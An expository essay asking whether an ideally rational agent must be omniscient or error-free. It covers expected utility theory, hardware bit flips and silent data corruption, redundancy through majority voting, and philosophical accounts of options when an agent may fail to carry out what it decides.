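# Must an ideally rational agent be omniscient or free of error? Physical error in decision theory

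## What makes an agent ideally rational, and which perfections does that include?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it should do. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The theory centres on the ideally rational agent, whose beliefs and choices meet every requirement of a given theory of rational belief and choice. Real agents fall short of this ideal, partly because they are physical things that can mishear a word, drop a cup they meant to hold, or lose a digit halfway through a sum. Whether such mishaps are failures of rationality or only bad luck depends on which perfections the ideal includes, and the phrase "ideal agent" often refers to several perfections at once.

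The "economic man" of older economics combines two distinct perfections, knowledge of the facts and computing power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as having complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve whatever optimisation problem results. An agent could have one perfection without the other, and the theory of choice that most decision theorists now start from does not require perfect foresight.

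### Choosing well without knowing the facts

Take a case from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a course text on decision theory. A forager finds a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap. Two actions are open to her, eating it and leaving it. Which outcome follows depends on the state of the world, here the kind of mushroom it is. She attaches to each outcome a utility, a number for how much she wants it: +1 for a good meal, −100 for death, −1 for going hungry. To each state she attaches a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1: 0.8 for paddy straw and 0.2 for death cap. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the credence in the state that would produce it:

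EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ)

Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving it has an expected utility of −1, since she goes hungry either way. A rational agent chooses an act with the greatest expected utility, so she leaves it.

If the mushroom was a paddy straw, she goes hungry when she could have eaten it safely, but she has made no mistake. The same text describes a doctor who recommends a smallpox vaccination for a child during an outbreak, knowing that the vaccine kills about one child in a million. The vaccinated child dies. The recommendation was wrong given the facts but right given the doctor's information, and the theory of rational choice concerns choice in light of information.

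Rationality and factual omniscience can lead to different acts. Suppose ten miners are trapped together in one of two flooding shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. There are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. If the rescuer thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one leads to five expected deaths. A rescuer who counts only lives should therefore block neither, while knowing for certain that another act would turn out better. An omniscient rescuer would block the shaft the miners are in. Factual omniscience is therefore not just a higher degree of the rationality that decision theory describes.

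In the mushroom example, the forager's utilities make eating the better act only if her credence that the mushroom is a death cap is below 2/101, or just under 2%. An unlikely possibility can outweigh a likely one if the stakes are high enough, which is why a small chance of error in the agent itself might matter.

### Two ways to weigh an act

The kind of mushroom does not depend on what the forager does, but many states do depend on the agent's act, and each act then needs its own set of probabilities. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she will have had more fun if she does not study. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns a value of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to not studying and passing, and −2 to not studying and failing. Not studying has the higher value whether she passes or fails, but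 her reasoning is flawed because, by her own estimate, studying raises her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9.

Decision theorists disagree about what those weights should be. In evidential decision theory (EDT) they are ordinary conditional credences:

EU_e(A) = U(O₁) · Cr(S₁ | A) + … + U(Oₙ) · Cr(Sₙ | A)

Here Cr(S | A), the credence in S given A, is Cr(S and A) divided by Cr(A). In causal decision theory (CDT) the weight is the credence in the state on the supposition that the agent *were* to perform the act, which a double stroke marks:

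EU_c(A) = U(O₁) · Cr(S₁ // A) + … + U(Oₙ) · Cr(Sₙ // A)

A historical example from the same text shows how the two kinds of supposing differ. Suppose that Germany in fact had nuclear weapons in 1944. Since nobody used them, something must have prevented it, perhaps sabotage. But if Germany *had* had them, Hitler would probably have used them. When we suppose evidentially, we keep what we know about the aftermath and revise our account of what led to it, whereas when we suppose causally, we keep the past fixed, change the one event, and work out what would follow.

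This makes no difference for the student, because her probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 reflect what studying causes. Both theories give studying an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1 and not studying 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls an act's tendency to cause good states efficacy and its being a sign of them auspiciousness, and notes that an act often has both. An act can be a sign of a good state without helping to cause it, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty according to its forecast of the agent's choice.

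The fraction that defines Cr(S | A) has no value when Cr(A) is zero. So an agent already certain that it will not take some act has, by this definition, no conditional credences with which to evaluate that act evidentially.

### Learning, and what kind of theory this is

Credences should change with evidence, and the standard rule for changing them is conditionalisation. When the agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in any hypothesis H becomes its old credence in H given E:

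Cr_new(H) = Cr_old(H and E) / Cr_old(E)

Suppose the forager tests the mushroom with a strip that turns red for 90 in 100 death caps and 10 in 100 paddy straws, and the strip stays white. Before the test, her credence was 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 that the mushroom was a death cap and the strip would stay white, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 that it was a paddy straw and the strip would stay white. Her new credence that it is a death cap is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.027. That is roughly a seventh of her earlier credence of 0.2, but still too high for her to eat the mushroom.

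Hardly anyone calculates expected utility when deciding about a mushroom, and the theory does not depend on anyone doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic to distinguish normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories. Peano's axioms for the natural numbers are the normative standard for adding correctly. A descriptive theory covers how people or computers actually add. A prescriptive theory covers how to improve their adding, and a curriculum for children will differ from one for adults, although the right answers are the same for both. Economists have often used expected utility theory descriptively, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, while philosophers mostly treat it as a norm.

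Physical error seems to belong in normative theory, rather than in prescriptive theory with poor arithmetic and forgetfulness. The chance that an agent's hand will slip is a fact about the world, like the chance of rain, and normative theory already has a rule for choosing when the facts are uncertain.

### Five perfections under one name

The standard axioms, in the version John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, are four conditions on preferences among lotteries, which are options with known chances of various prizes. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). A prize that two lotteries offer with the same probability makes no difference to the comparison (independence). The agent will accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, for the sake of a modest gain (continuity). Many people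 resist continuity when the bad outcome is death, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage proved a similar result in 1954 for agents who have to supply the probabilities themselves.

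These requirements do not include factual omniscience, which is knowing every fact about the world. Savage's states are the things the agent is uncertain about, and one of his axioms excludes an all-knowing agent. It requires that the agent can divide the possibilities into events so improbable that attaching a terrible outcome to any one of them would not reverse a given preference. An agent certain of the actual state cannot do this, because one event in any division has credence 1. Savage needed the axiom for his mathematics, so this does not prove that knowing everything is irrational, but it does suggest that he did not have such an agent in mind.

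The probability calculus, by contrast, does require logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from one's beliefs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a £100 prize for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple arithmetic that everyone is confident of, so by the rules of probability everyone should be confident of the answer too. Savage worried that his theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The amount of computation required also grows very quickly with the number of beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports Christopher Cherniak's calculation that an ultra-fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to check 140 independent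 beliefs fully for consistency. It is disputed whether rationality requires as much as the probability axioms do.

The axioms of preference do not mention perception, which enters decision theory through conditionalisation. Once an agent has conditionalised on E, its credence in E is 1, and it stays at 1 for as long as the agent changes its beliefs only in this way. The forager's calculation allows for a strip that stays white on a death cap, but not for her misreading a red strip as white in poor light. If E is "the strip is white", the rule assumes that she has perceived the strip correctly. If E is "the strip looks white to me", the rule assumes only that she is right about how the strip looks to her. The rule does not determine which of the two she has learned.

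Decision theory also tacitly assumes that agents carry out their choices without error. For Savage, an act is a function from states to outcomes, so an agent who chooses an act gets whatever outcome it assigns to the actual state, and cannot choose one act but perform another. Richard Jeffrey's theory, the classic form of evidential decision theory, assumes much the same by treating acts as propositions that the agent has the power to make true. Either framework can allow for physical error if the state includes whether the agent's hand slips and the agent chooses among attempts instead of completed deeds. The axioms permit this, but the textbook matrices leave it out.

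The remaining perfection is faultless computation, meaning that nothing corrupts the process by which the agent forms its beliefs and decisions. This differs from logical omniscience. A pocket calculator may run for years without corrupting a digit and still be unable to prove a theorem, while a stray particle could spoil a result in a machine of unlimited power. The axioms leave faultless computation open because they constrain which preferences an agent has, not how it formed them. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, whatever the ideal agent's evidence entails already has credence 1, so the agent does not calculate and has no process that could go wrong. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise describes standard Bayesianism, the theory of rational credence used here, as assuming that everything is instantly accessible.

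If an agent reaches its preferences by a reasoning process, "faultless" can mean that the process made no errors or that it could not have made any. An agent whose reasoning *could* have gone wrong, but did not, has exactly the preferences it should have and violates no axiom. It falls short of the ideal only if a rational agent must also be incapable of error. There is some reason to require more than the right preferences, since an agent that picked its acts at random and hit the best one every time by luck would hardly seem rational. But requiring that good choices come from a reliable process is much weaker than requiring that the process be infallible.

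### What the idealising is for

How much any of this matters depends on why one idealises. Some treat the ideal as a standard to approximate. For them, an agent that errs once in a billion steps is very nearly ideal, provided there is a sensible measure of distance from the ideal. Some statisticians have constructed indices of how incoherent a set of credences is. Others take the axioms to define rationality. The usual argument is that someone who prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with and less money. On this view, an agent that falls even slightly short of the definition is not ideally rational, but the definition doesn't mention steady hands or good eyesight, so an agent can lack them and still be ideally rational.

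The third use is simplification. Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, compares the agent who knows every logical truth to the frictionless plane in physics, which is unsuitable for studying some phenomena and appropriate for others. The comparison seems right. Friction can be ignored when timing a heavy ball down a smooth ramp, but not when designing brakes. Similarly, leaving out tiny chances of error would be harmless if they never changed what it is rational to do. The forager's two-in-a-hundred threshold is a reason to check this case by case.

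### Where error gets in

Doyle, writing on economic rationality as a guide to how one should think, describes an intelligent agent as repeatedly perceiving, inferring, choosing and acting. A physical agent can fail at any of these steps, and the failures fall into three kinds. In a perception error, the agent receives an observation that does not match the world. In a computation error, its inferring or choosing is corrupted. In an execution error, it does something other than what it chose, as when the forager decides to leave the mushroom but drops it in the basket from habit.

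The first two kinds of error leave the middle of the cycle intact. The forager who misread the strip did the best she could with the information she had, and the one whose hand went astray decided correctly. Computation error is harder to classify. Suppose the forager is a robot, and a bit that stores a minus sign flips in its memory. If the flip hits the product 0.2 × (−100) partway through the sum, eating comes out at 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 and the robot eats against its own credences and utilities, which is irrational by the theory's own standard. But if the flip hits the stored utility of death, turning −100 into +100, the robot reaches the same 20.8 by correct arithmetic from what are now its desires, and it eats the mushroom without violating any axiom.

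## How often do physical agents err, and can the chance be brought to zero?

Bits flip in real machines, as well as in the invented case of the robot that eats a death cap. Engineers count these flips, and their counts give a rough idea of how likely a physical agent is to err. Whether a better-built agent could avoid error altogether depends on the physics that causes the flips.

### How a particle flips a bit

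A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, where, for example, charge stands for 1 and no charge for 0. A soft error changes the bit without damaging the hardware. One cause is cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles, usually protons, thrown out by supernovae or occasionally the Sun. When one strikes a nucleus high in the atmosphere, it starts a cascade of secondary particles. Some of these are neutrons, which carry no charge and so pass easily through air, roofs and ceilings. Nearly all of them pass through a chip too, but now and then one hits a silicon nucleus and knocks out charged fragments, which free electrons along a short track. If enough of this stray charge collects in a cell, the bit flips. The next time the computer writes to the cell, it erases the error, leaving no trace in the chip.

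The atmosphere absorbs much of the cascade, so the risk grows with altitude. It also grows during solar storms. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, a page from the Belgian solar data centre, estimates around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of the November 2025 storm. The University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026) describes worse storms, in which upsets in an aircraft's electronics could rise from a few per hour to thousands.

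### How often memory and processors go wrong

On the ground, cosmic rays may cause very few of the errors in computer memory. In *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024) compared two years of error logs from MareNostrum 3, a supercomputer in Barcelona with more than 25,000 memory modules, with readings from a neutron detector elsewhere in Spain. Over that time the computer's error-correcting memory repaired 4.5 million errors and failed to repair 71. The researchers found no sign that cosmic rays influenced either number, and some of the lowest monthly counts of unrepaired errors fell in the months with the most neutrons. MareNostrum 3 stood only 100 metres above sea level, and the researchers would like someone to repeat the analysis at a higher altitude.

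The logs cover about 2 trillion megabyte-hours, where one megabyte-hour is one megabyte of memory in use for one hour. At the error rates in the logs, a computer with 16 gigabytes of this memory would average roughly 200 years between unrepaired errors and a little over a day between repaired ones. The second average is misleading because the repaired errors came in bursts of up to about 10,000 in a single hour.

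Processors are a bigger worry than memory because usually nothing checks their results. Defects in the silicon often cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware computes a wrong result and leaves no trace of the error. According to Meta (2025), this now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices, whereas the industry had brought soft errors down to about one per million. Google engineers estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) that defective chips pass factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of 1,168 graphics processors over two and a half years, memory went over 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the hardware.

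These rates may well be too low. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 graphics processors that had silently miscomputed while training language models at ByteDance. Some defects appeared only with age, and some devices passed general stress tests but failed on particular training data. In the team's experience, the standard tests miss more than 60% of defective devices. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by researchers in the field, calls measuring the rate of silent errors a contradiction in terms.

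The wrong results also usually don't look wrong. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent hardware faults in a data-centre graphics processor. Only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinities or the code for "not a number", which a program can easily catch. More than 60% of the bit-flip events changed more than one bit. Because the team introduced the faults deliberately, these figures don't measure how often errors happen.

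Soft errors may be rare and roughly equally likely in every calculation, but a defective chip can give correct results for almost all inputs and repeatedly give wrong results for a few particular ones. If the mushroom robot had such a defect, it might get this one sum wrong every time it came across this kind of mushroom, and doing the sum again on the same chip would not help.

### Blaming a cosmic ray

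A soft error leaves no mark, so people usually infer that a particle caused it because they can find no other explanation. In a Belgian election in 2003, one candidate received more votes than was logically possible. A recount gave the candidate 4,096 fewer and left every other total unchanged. Cook points out in *Cosmic rays flipping bits* that 4,096 is 2 to the 12th power, which is the amount a total gains when one particular bit changes from 0 to 1. The discrepancy is good evidence that a bit flipped, but it gives no evidence of the cause.

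The same goes for a well-known moment in the video game *Super Mario 64*, when Mario shot up to a higher platform during a player's run. One changed bit in the number that stores his height would produce the jump. Ladkin (2021), in *Cosmic Ray(?) Bit Flip*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, calls the cosmic-ray explanation "an assumption well beyond any evidence". He thinks radiation from impurities in the chip is more likely near sea level. A commenter on Cook's post recalls that early Intel memory had this problem because its makers had used water from downstream of an old uranium mine in the ceramic packaging.

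The most expensive case so far began on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the US investigators' records. Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data" on which the flight controls depend. Regulators then grounded the affected aircraft until operators had fixed the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls pitch and roll. Airbus counted about 6,000 aircraft as potentially affected, and the fix for most of them was to reinstall an older version of the software.

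Nobody observed a particle here either. SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but radiation. The Sun was quiet that day, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible cause. The University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) calls the reference to intense solar radiation "somewhat puzzling", since the aircraft would have met only normal levels for its altitude. In July 2026 EASA, the European regulator, replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which names a computer malfunction as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. NTSB Reports lists the American investigation as ongoing.

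Even if a particle did strike, it was only part of the cause. EASA attributes the aircraft's susceptibility to a software update. Cosmic rays presumably hit these computers before the update too, but the older software kept any resulting errors from affecting the aircraft. So the chance of a bit flip can be very different from the chance of a wrong action, and a designer has far more control over the latter.

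In an earlier Airbus accident, in 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units had sent false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. Two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart got past the software's checks, and the flight computers lowered the nose to escape a stall that wasn't happening. This was a perception error that a design flaw let through. Accounts differ on whether radiation played a part. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) says that investigators thought a particle might have flipped a bit in the unit, while SIDC says the investigators considered this extremely unlikely.

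### Tunnelling, heat and neurons

Lead shielding and pure materials would reduce radiation, but some sources of error would remain even in a perfectly shielded machine. One is quantum tunnelling. A particle without enough energy to get over a barrier still has some chance of turning up on the other side. For a simple barrier of thickness L, a rough estimate of that chance is

T = exp(−2L√(2m(V − E)) / ħ)

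where m is the particle's mass, V − E is the energy it is short of, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For an electron that is one electron volt short and meets a barrier one nanometre thick, the exponent is about −10.2, so T is about 4 in 100,000. That is the chance on each try, and an electron confined in a space that small makes an enormous number of tries every second. A barrier that thin will not hold a stored charge for long. If the barrier is ten times as thick, T drops to about 3 in 10⁴⁵.

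For everyday objects the chance is far smaller. If a one-gram paper clip is a millijoule short of clearing a barrier a centimetre thick, its chance T of tunnelling through is about exp(−2.7 × 10²⁹). (A millijoule would lift the paper clip about ten centimetres.) Written as a decimal, T has more than 10²⁹ zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit. Trying a million billion times a second since the Big Bang would remove fewer than 40 of those zeros from the chance of at least one success. The chance is still not zero, which is why philosophers find tunnelling useful as an example.

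Heat is a more practical concern. The atoms in any object above absolute zero jostle at random, and occasionally this pushes a bit over the energy barrier that keeps it in place. The chance on each try is about exp(−B/Q), where B is the height of the barrier and Q is the scale of thermal energy, roughly a fortieth of an electron volt at room temperature. This chance falls steeply as the barrier rises. Suppose each bit on a magnetic disk is a magnetised patch that gets a billion tries per second, a conventional assumption. A patch then flips about once in seven years if its barrier is 40 times Q, and about once in 3.6 billion years if its barrier is 60 times Q. But a disk with ten trillion patches with the higher barrier would still lose a bit about every three hours unless something corrected the errors.

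Brains are noisy too. A neuron signals by letting charged atoms through tiny pores in its membrane, and heat makes these pores open and close partly at random. When a signal reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the synapse often fails to release the chemical that would pass the signal on. So a neuron may respond slightly differently to the same input. Pooling the activity of many neurons averages out some of this noise. It is much less clear how many human slips come from neural noise and how many from inattention or habit.

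### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann, who had published the axioms of preference with Morgenstern in 1944, took up the problem of noisy parts in a 1956 paper, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His basic device was the majority vote. Run three copies of a computation that has a yes-or-no answer, and accept the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose that each copy errs with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Together these come to

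3p² − 2p³

If each copy errs independently with probability 0.001, a majority vote of three copies is wrong with probability about 0.000003, and a vote of five is wrong about once in a hundred million times. Voting helps only if each copy is right more often than not, and it makes error more likely if each copy is usually wrong.

Memory can be protected with less redundancy. A typical scheme stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, making a 72-bit word. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one to flip back, but the scheme cannot repair two flips in the same word. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) studies bits that flip because a program keeps accessing a nearby row of memory. At the highest rate in its experiments, 7.6 flips per 100,000 bits, codes that can repair one bit leave an uncorrectable error with a probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. This matches the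 estimated chance of two flips in a 72-bit word, which contains 2,556 pairs of bits (2,556 × 0.000076² ≈ 0.000015). These codes protect only data that a machine stores or transmits, and Zheng and colleagues found that they do not catch a processor's calculation errors.

Voting has a weak point, which is that the voter is also made of matter. Let the voter report the wrong answer with probability ε. The chance of a wrong result is then

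ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

If the voter errs as often as each copy, so that ε and p are both 0.001, the chance of error with three copies and a voter is 0.001003, slightly higher than with one copy alone.

Von Neumann multiplied the voters as well. In a long computation, three voters after each stage can each take in all three answers, and the next stage outvotes any one voter that was wrong. This stops errors from accumulating as long as ε is below 1/6. Above that, the chance that an answer is right drifts towards 1/2, however good the inputs were. He then replaced each group of three with a large bundle of parallel lines, and showed that with good enough components, the chance of the whole bundle carrying the wrong message can be made as small as one likes by adding lines. But the bundle eventually has to produce a single action, such as the robot picking the mushroom or leaving it. An engineer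 can make the part that turns the verdict into a movement large, slow and very dependable, but its chance of failure will still be above zero.

Shared causes set another lower limit on the chance of error. The formula 3p² − 2p³ assumes that the copies fail independently, but three robots that misread the same strip in the same poor light will all agree to eat the mushroom. Suppose that one time in 100,000 a single event, such as a power surge, corrupts all the copies in the same way. The overall chance of error is then at least 0.00001, more than three times the value given by the formula, and adding a hundred copies exposed to the same surge would not bring it below 0.00001.

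Aircraft designers try to avoid this by using computers with different hardware and software. According to *Astronomy*, the A320 has two ELACs and three other flight computers that check one another's calculations. The JetBlue aircraft pitched down anyway. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators (BEA), says this probably happened during a switchover between ELACs. If so, the aircraft pitched down while using its own protection against error.

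Each of these protections takes extra silicon, power, weight or time. Thicker barriers and extra copies can cut the chance of error by a factor of thousands or billions, but no finite number of such cuts reaches zero. The tunnelling estimate reaches zero only if the barrier or the mass is infinite, and the thermal one only if the barrier is infinite or the temperature is absolute zero. A builder willing to use more resources can therefore make an agent's errors rarer, but not impossible, and an agent that knows this should have some credence, however small, that it will malfunction.

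## How should an agent choose when it may fail to do what it decides?

An agent that knows it will sometimes malfunction has to allow for the chance that it will choose an act and fail to perform it. The textbook formula for expected utility ignores this chance. It assumes that an agent can perform any action it chooses, which the philosopher John Pollock called "action omnipotence". In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) argued that the assumption leads to bad choices and that it holds for no action.

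### Failing to act, and failing even to try

Pollock gives the example of choosing between going to a film and staying at home with a book. Suppose you would enjoy the film more, but you can only get there by bus, and you think there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. The possibility of a strike should affect your choice. But it makes no difference to the expected utility of going to the film, because in every case where you go, the bus is running.

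The problem remains even if we consider only the simplest bodily movements. Suppose someone offers you $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes' time, or $100 for wiggling your right one. You must choose now, and your right finger is paralysed, though the paralysis may wear off in time. Even if your chance of managing it is one in a thousand, the expected value of wiggling the right finger is $100, so the formula favours it.

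The usual remedy is to treat the options as attempts. Trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 times the chance of success, so you should choose it only if that chance is above one in ten. Pollock once accepted this remedy, but he came to think that people cannot always try. Suppose he shows you a wooden block, burns it to ashes in front of you, and asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. Your belief that the block is gone stops you, so you would be just as unable to try if he had fooled you and the block were safe. If he had burnt it without your knowledge, you could still try, for instance by switching on paint sprayers you believed were pointing at it.

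A decision also always precedes the act, if only by a fraction of a second, and in that time the agent may lose the ability to try. Pollock therefore counts an action as infallibly performable only if the agent is certain both that it will be able to try and that it will succeed if it tries. He doubts that any action meets this standard, and given how physical agents fail, he seems to be right.

### Pollock's repair

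An agent should value an action it may be unable to perform by the expected value of *trying* to perform it. Multiplying the action's value by the chance of success is too crude, because an attempt can do harm even if it fails. You can pull a muscle on a boulder that never moves. The expected value of trying includes such harms, and it covers execution errors too. For example, one possible outcome of a robot's trying to turn on a light is that it knocks over a lamp while reaching for the switch.

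This still leaves out the chance that the agent will be unable to try. Pollock shows that multiplying by that chance can give the wrong answer. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Action A would bring you another $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Action B would certainly bring you another $1. You should choose A, since half a chance of $10 is better than a certain $1. But trying A leads to a total of $20, and half of that is $10, while B leads to a total of $11. The mistake is to discount the $10 that you will get in any case. Pollock's measure discounts only what the attempt adds:

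P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that you can try A)]

A now scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and B scores 11 − 10 = 1. The last term assumes that you *can* try A because being able to try may itself be good news. Suppose you have a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill. You can try to turn that bill around in your hand only if you have won it, so trying is a sign that you have $20. But turning it around adds no value, since you would have the $20 anyway.

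Pollock proves that the measure, which looks made to fit the examples, ranks actions in the same order as the expected values of conditional policies of the form "try A if you can try A, and otherwise do nothing". In the example, the policy for A has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, and the policy for B has an expected value of 11. The difference is 4, which is also the difference between the two actions' scores of 5 and 1.

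Doing nothing is often a poor fallback, though. If you would find out in time that you couldn't try A, you could do B instead, and that policy is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 11 = 15.5. Pollock recognised that policies could take this wider form, and in a later book he made whole plans the objects of choice. Morton, reviewing *Thinking about Acting*, objects that people also make mistakes when following complicated procedures. A routine that saves memory and calculation may be harder to follow correctly, so the procedure that would be best if followed correctly may not be the best one to try to follow.

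### Are decisions the only real options?

*Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that philosophers have written little about what makes something an option. Hedden (2012) is an exception. He argues in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that an agent's options at a given moment are the decisions it can make then.

His main example is a hiker, Jane, who comes to a fast creek that reaches the middle of her thighs. She can ford it, but she seriously doubts that she can. Suppose that fording the creek has a utility of 10, finding an easier crossing upstream 6, and being swept away −100, and that she thinks she has a 90% chance of getting across if she steps in. Fording the creek means reaching the other side, so its expected utility is 10, which is higher than that of going upstream. But *deciding* to ford it has an expected utility of only 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so she should go upstream.

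Hedden sets three conditions on an option. The agent must be able to take it, the agent must believe that it can, and any other agent with the same beliefs and desires must have the same option. He supports the last condition by imagining a double of Jane who has the same thoughts at a similar creek but would not get across. If fording were an option for Jane and not for her double, neither could tell from her own point of view what she ought to do. Decisions seem to meet all three conditions, because the decisions people can make seem to depend only on their beliefs and desires.

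Pollock had already rejected this view, partly because a decision can have effects that the act does not. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife, though she might be delighted once he was running. He thought her anger irrelevant to whether he should run. Hedden disagrees, giving the case of a churchgoer who believes that God punishes people for deciding to skip church, but not for oversleeping. If she will probably oversleep anyway, staying home may have a high expected utility, yet deciding to stay home would be a mistake. Hedden seems right about the choice she faces, since she cannot choose to oversleep by accident. Pollock's question of whether the act is worth doing is reasonable, but an agent that may malfunction also has to ask what to decide.

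The view also covers agents who doubt their own willpower. Suppose a professor is invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and not write it. He expects that if he accepts, he won't write it. Hedden holds that the professor should decide to decline. If the professor is weak-willed, and weakness of will is a form of irrationality, he can be criticized for that weakness but not for taking it into account in his decision.

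Limiting an agent's options to decisions doesn't remove every possible failure, because a decision is also a physical event. Philosophers often imagine a demon who watches someone's brain and strikes him down if he is about to make a particular decision. Hedden replies that the requirements of rationality do not apply to a person whom such a demon is disrupting. Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that this is too lenient. Suppose a guardian angel would stop you from deciding to jump into a woodchipper. If you never consider jumping, but spend your savings on lottery tickets when you could have invested them, the angel's presence doesn't excuse your choice.

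Koon also gives a more ordinary example. Any agent could have a duplicate who has exactly the same thoughts but is about to die from a lightning strike. The duplicate has no time to complete a decision and so has no options. If agents with the same thoughts must have the same options, then no one has any, except perhaps a god. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the outside world, and he would let bodily movements count as options again.

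### Schwarz's robot

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, agrees that overt acts are the wrong options, and shows that treating them as options can have odd results. He is nearly certain that he can raise his arms, but there is a tiny chance that he is paralysed or is an armless brain in a vat, and he would hate either to be true. Raising his arms is incompatible with both, so if it were an option, his wish not to be paralysed would give him a reason to do so.

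He also doubts that ordinary descriptions of decisions are detailed enough. A marksman adjusting his aim to the wind chooses among thousands of slightly different settings of his joints. "I decide to hit the target" does not distinguish between them. The marksman couldn't describe the setting he chooses, and he might even be wrong about what he has decided.

Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot that wants to move left sends a command to its motors, but a slippery floor or a glass wall may stop it from moving. The robot's options are the commands, and its system of probabilities has a label for each one. It might give a probability of 0.8 to moving left given label X, and 0.2 to staying where it is. If it learns that the floor is wet, it might lower the probability of moving left to 0.5. The robot learns these probabilities by sending commands and observing the results. When it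 chooses, it becomes certain of the label, but the label by itself implies nothing about what the robot's body will do. Schwarz thinks we should model human choices in the same way.

The differences between these views matter little in Jane's case. If she is certain that she can decide and step in, Pollock's trying, Hedden's deciding and Schwarz's labelled command all lead to the same −1. If she might freeze on the bank, Pollock's policy and the expected utility of deciding both take that possibility into account. The views give different results when the decision has effects of its own, or when the agent doubts that it can decide.

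That last doubt is also a problem for Schwarz. Suppose you suspect that a demon will strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. You could complete that decision only if there were no demon, so your credence in being struck down, given the decision, is zero. The calculation therefore leaves out the danger, just as it left out drowning when fording was one of Jane's options. Schwarz finds this worrying and is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. An ideal agent could then have unreliable limbs but not an unreliable faculty of decision. If the options were instead *trying* to decide, the same question would arise about trying.

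### When a chance of malfunction changes the choice

For an agent that does control its decisions, it is easy to work out when execution errors matter. Let U(a) be the expected utility of doing a, e the chance of a malfunction after deciding on a, and M the value of what the malfunction brings about. The value of deciding on a is then

V(a) = (1 − e)U(a) + eM

Suppose first that e and M are the same for every option. The robot's power might fail, for example, with the same chance and the same result whatever it has decided. The term eM then cancels when we compare a with b:

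V(a) − V(b) = (1 − e)(U(a) − U(b))

As long as the probability of malfunction, e, is less than 1, deciding on the better act is still the better decision. An agent that malfunctions half the time should therefore make the same decision as one that never malfunctions.

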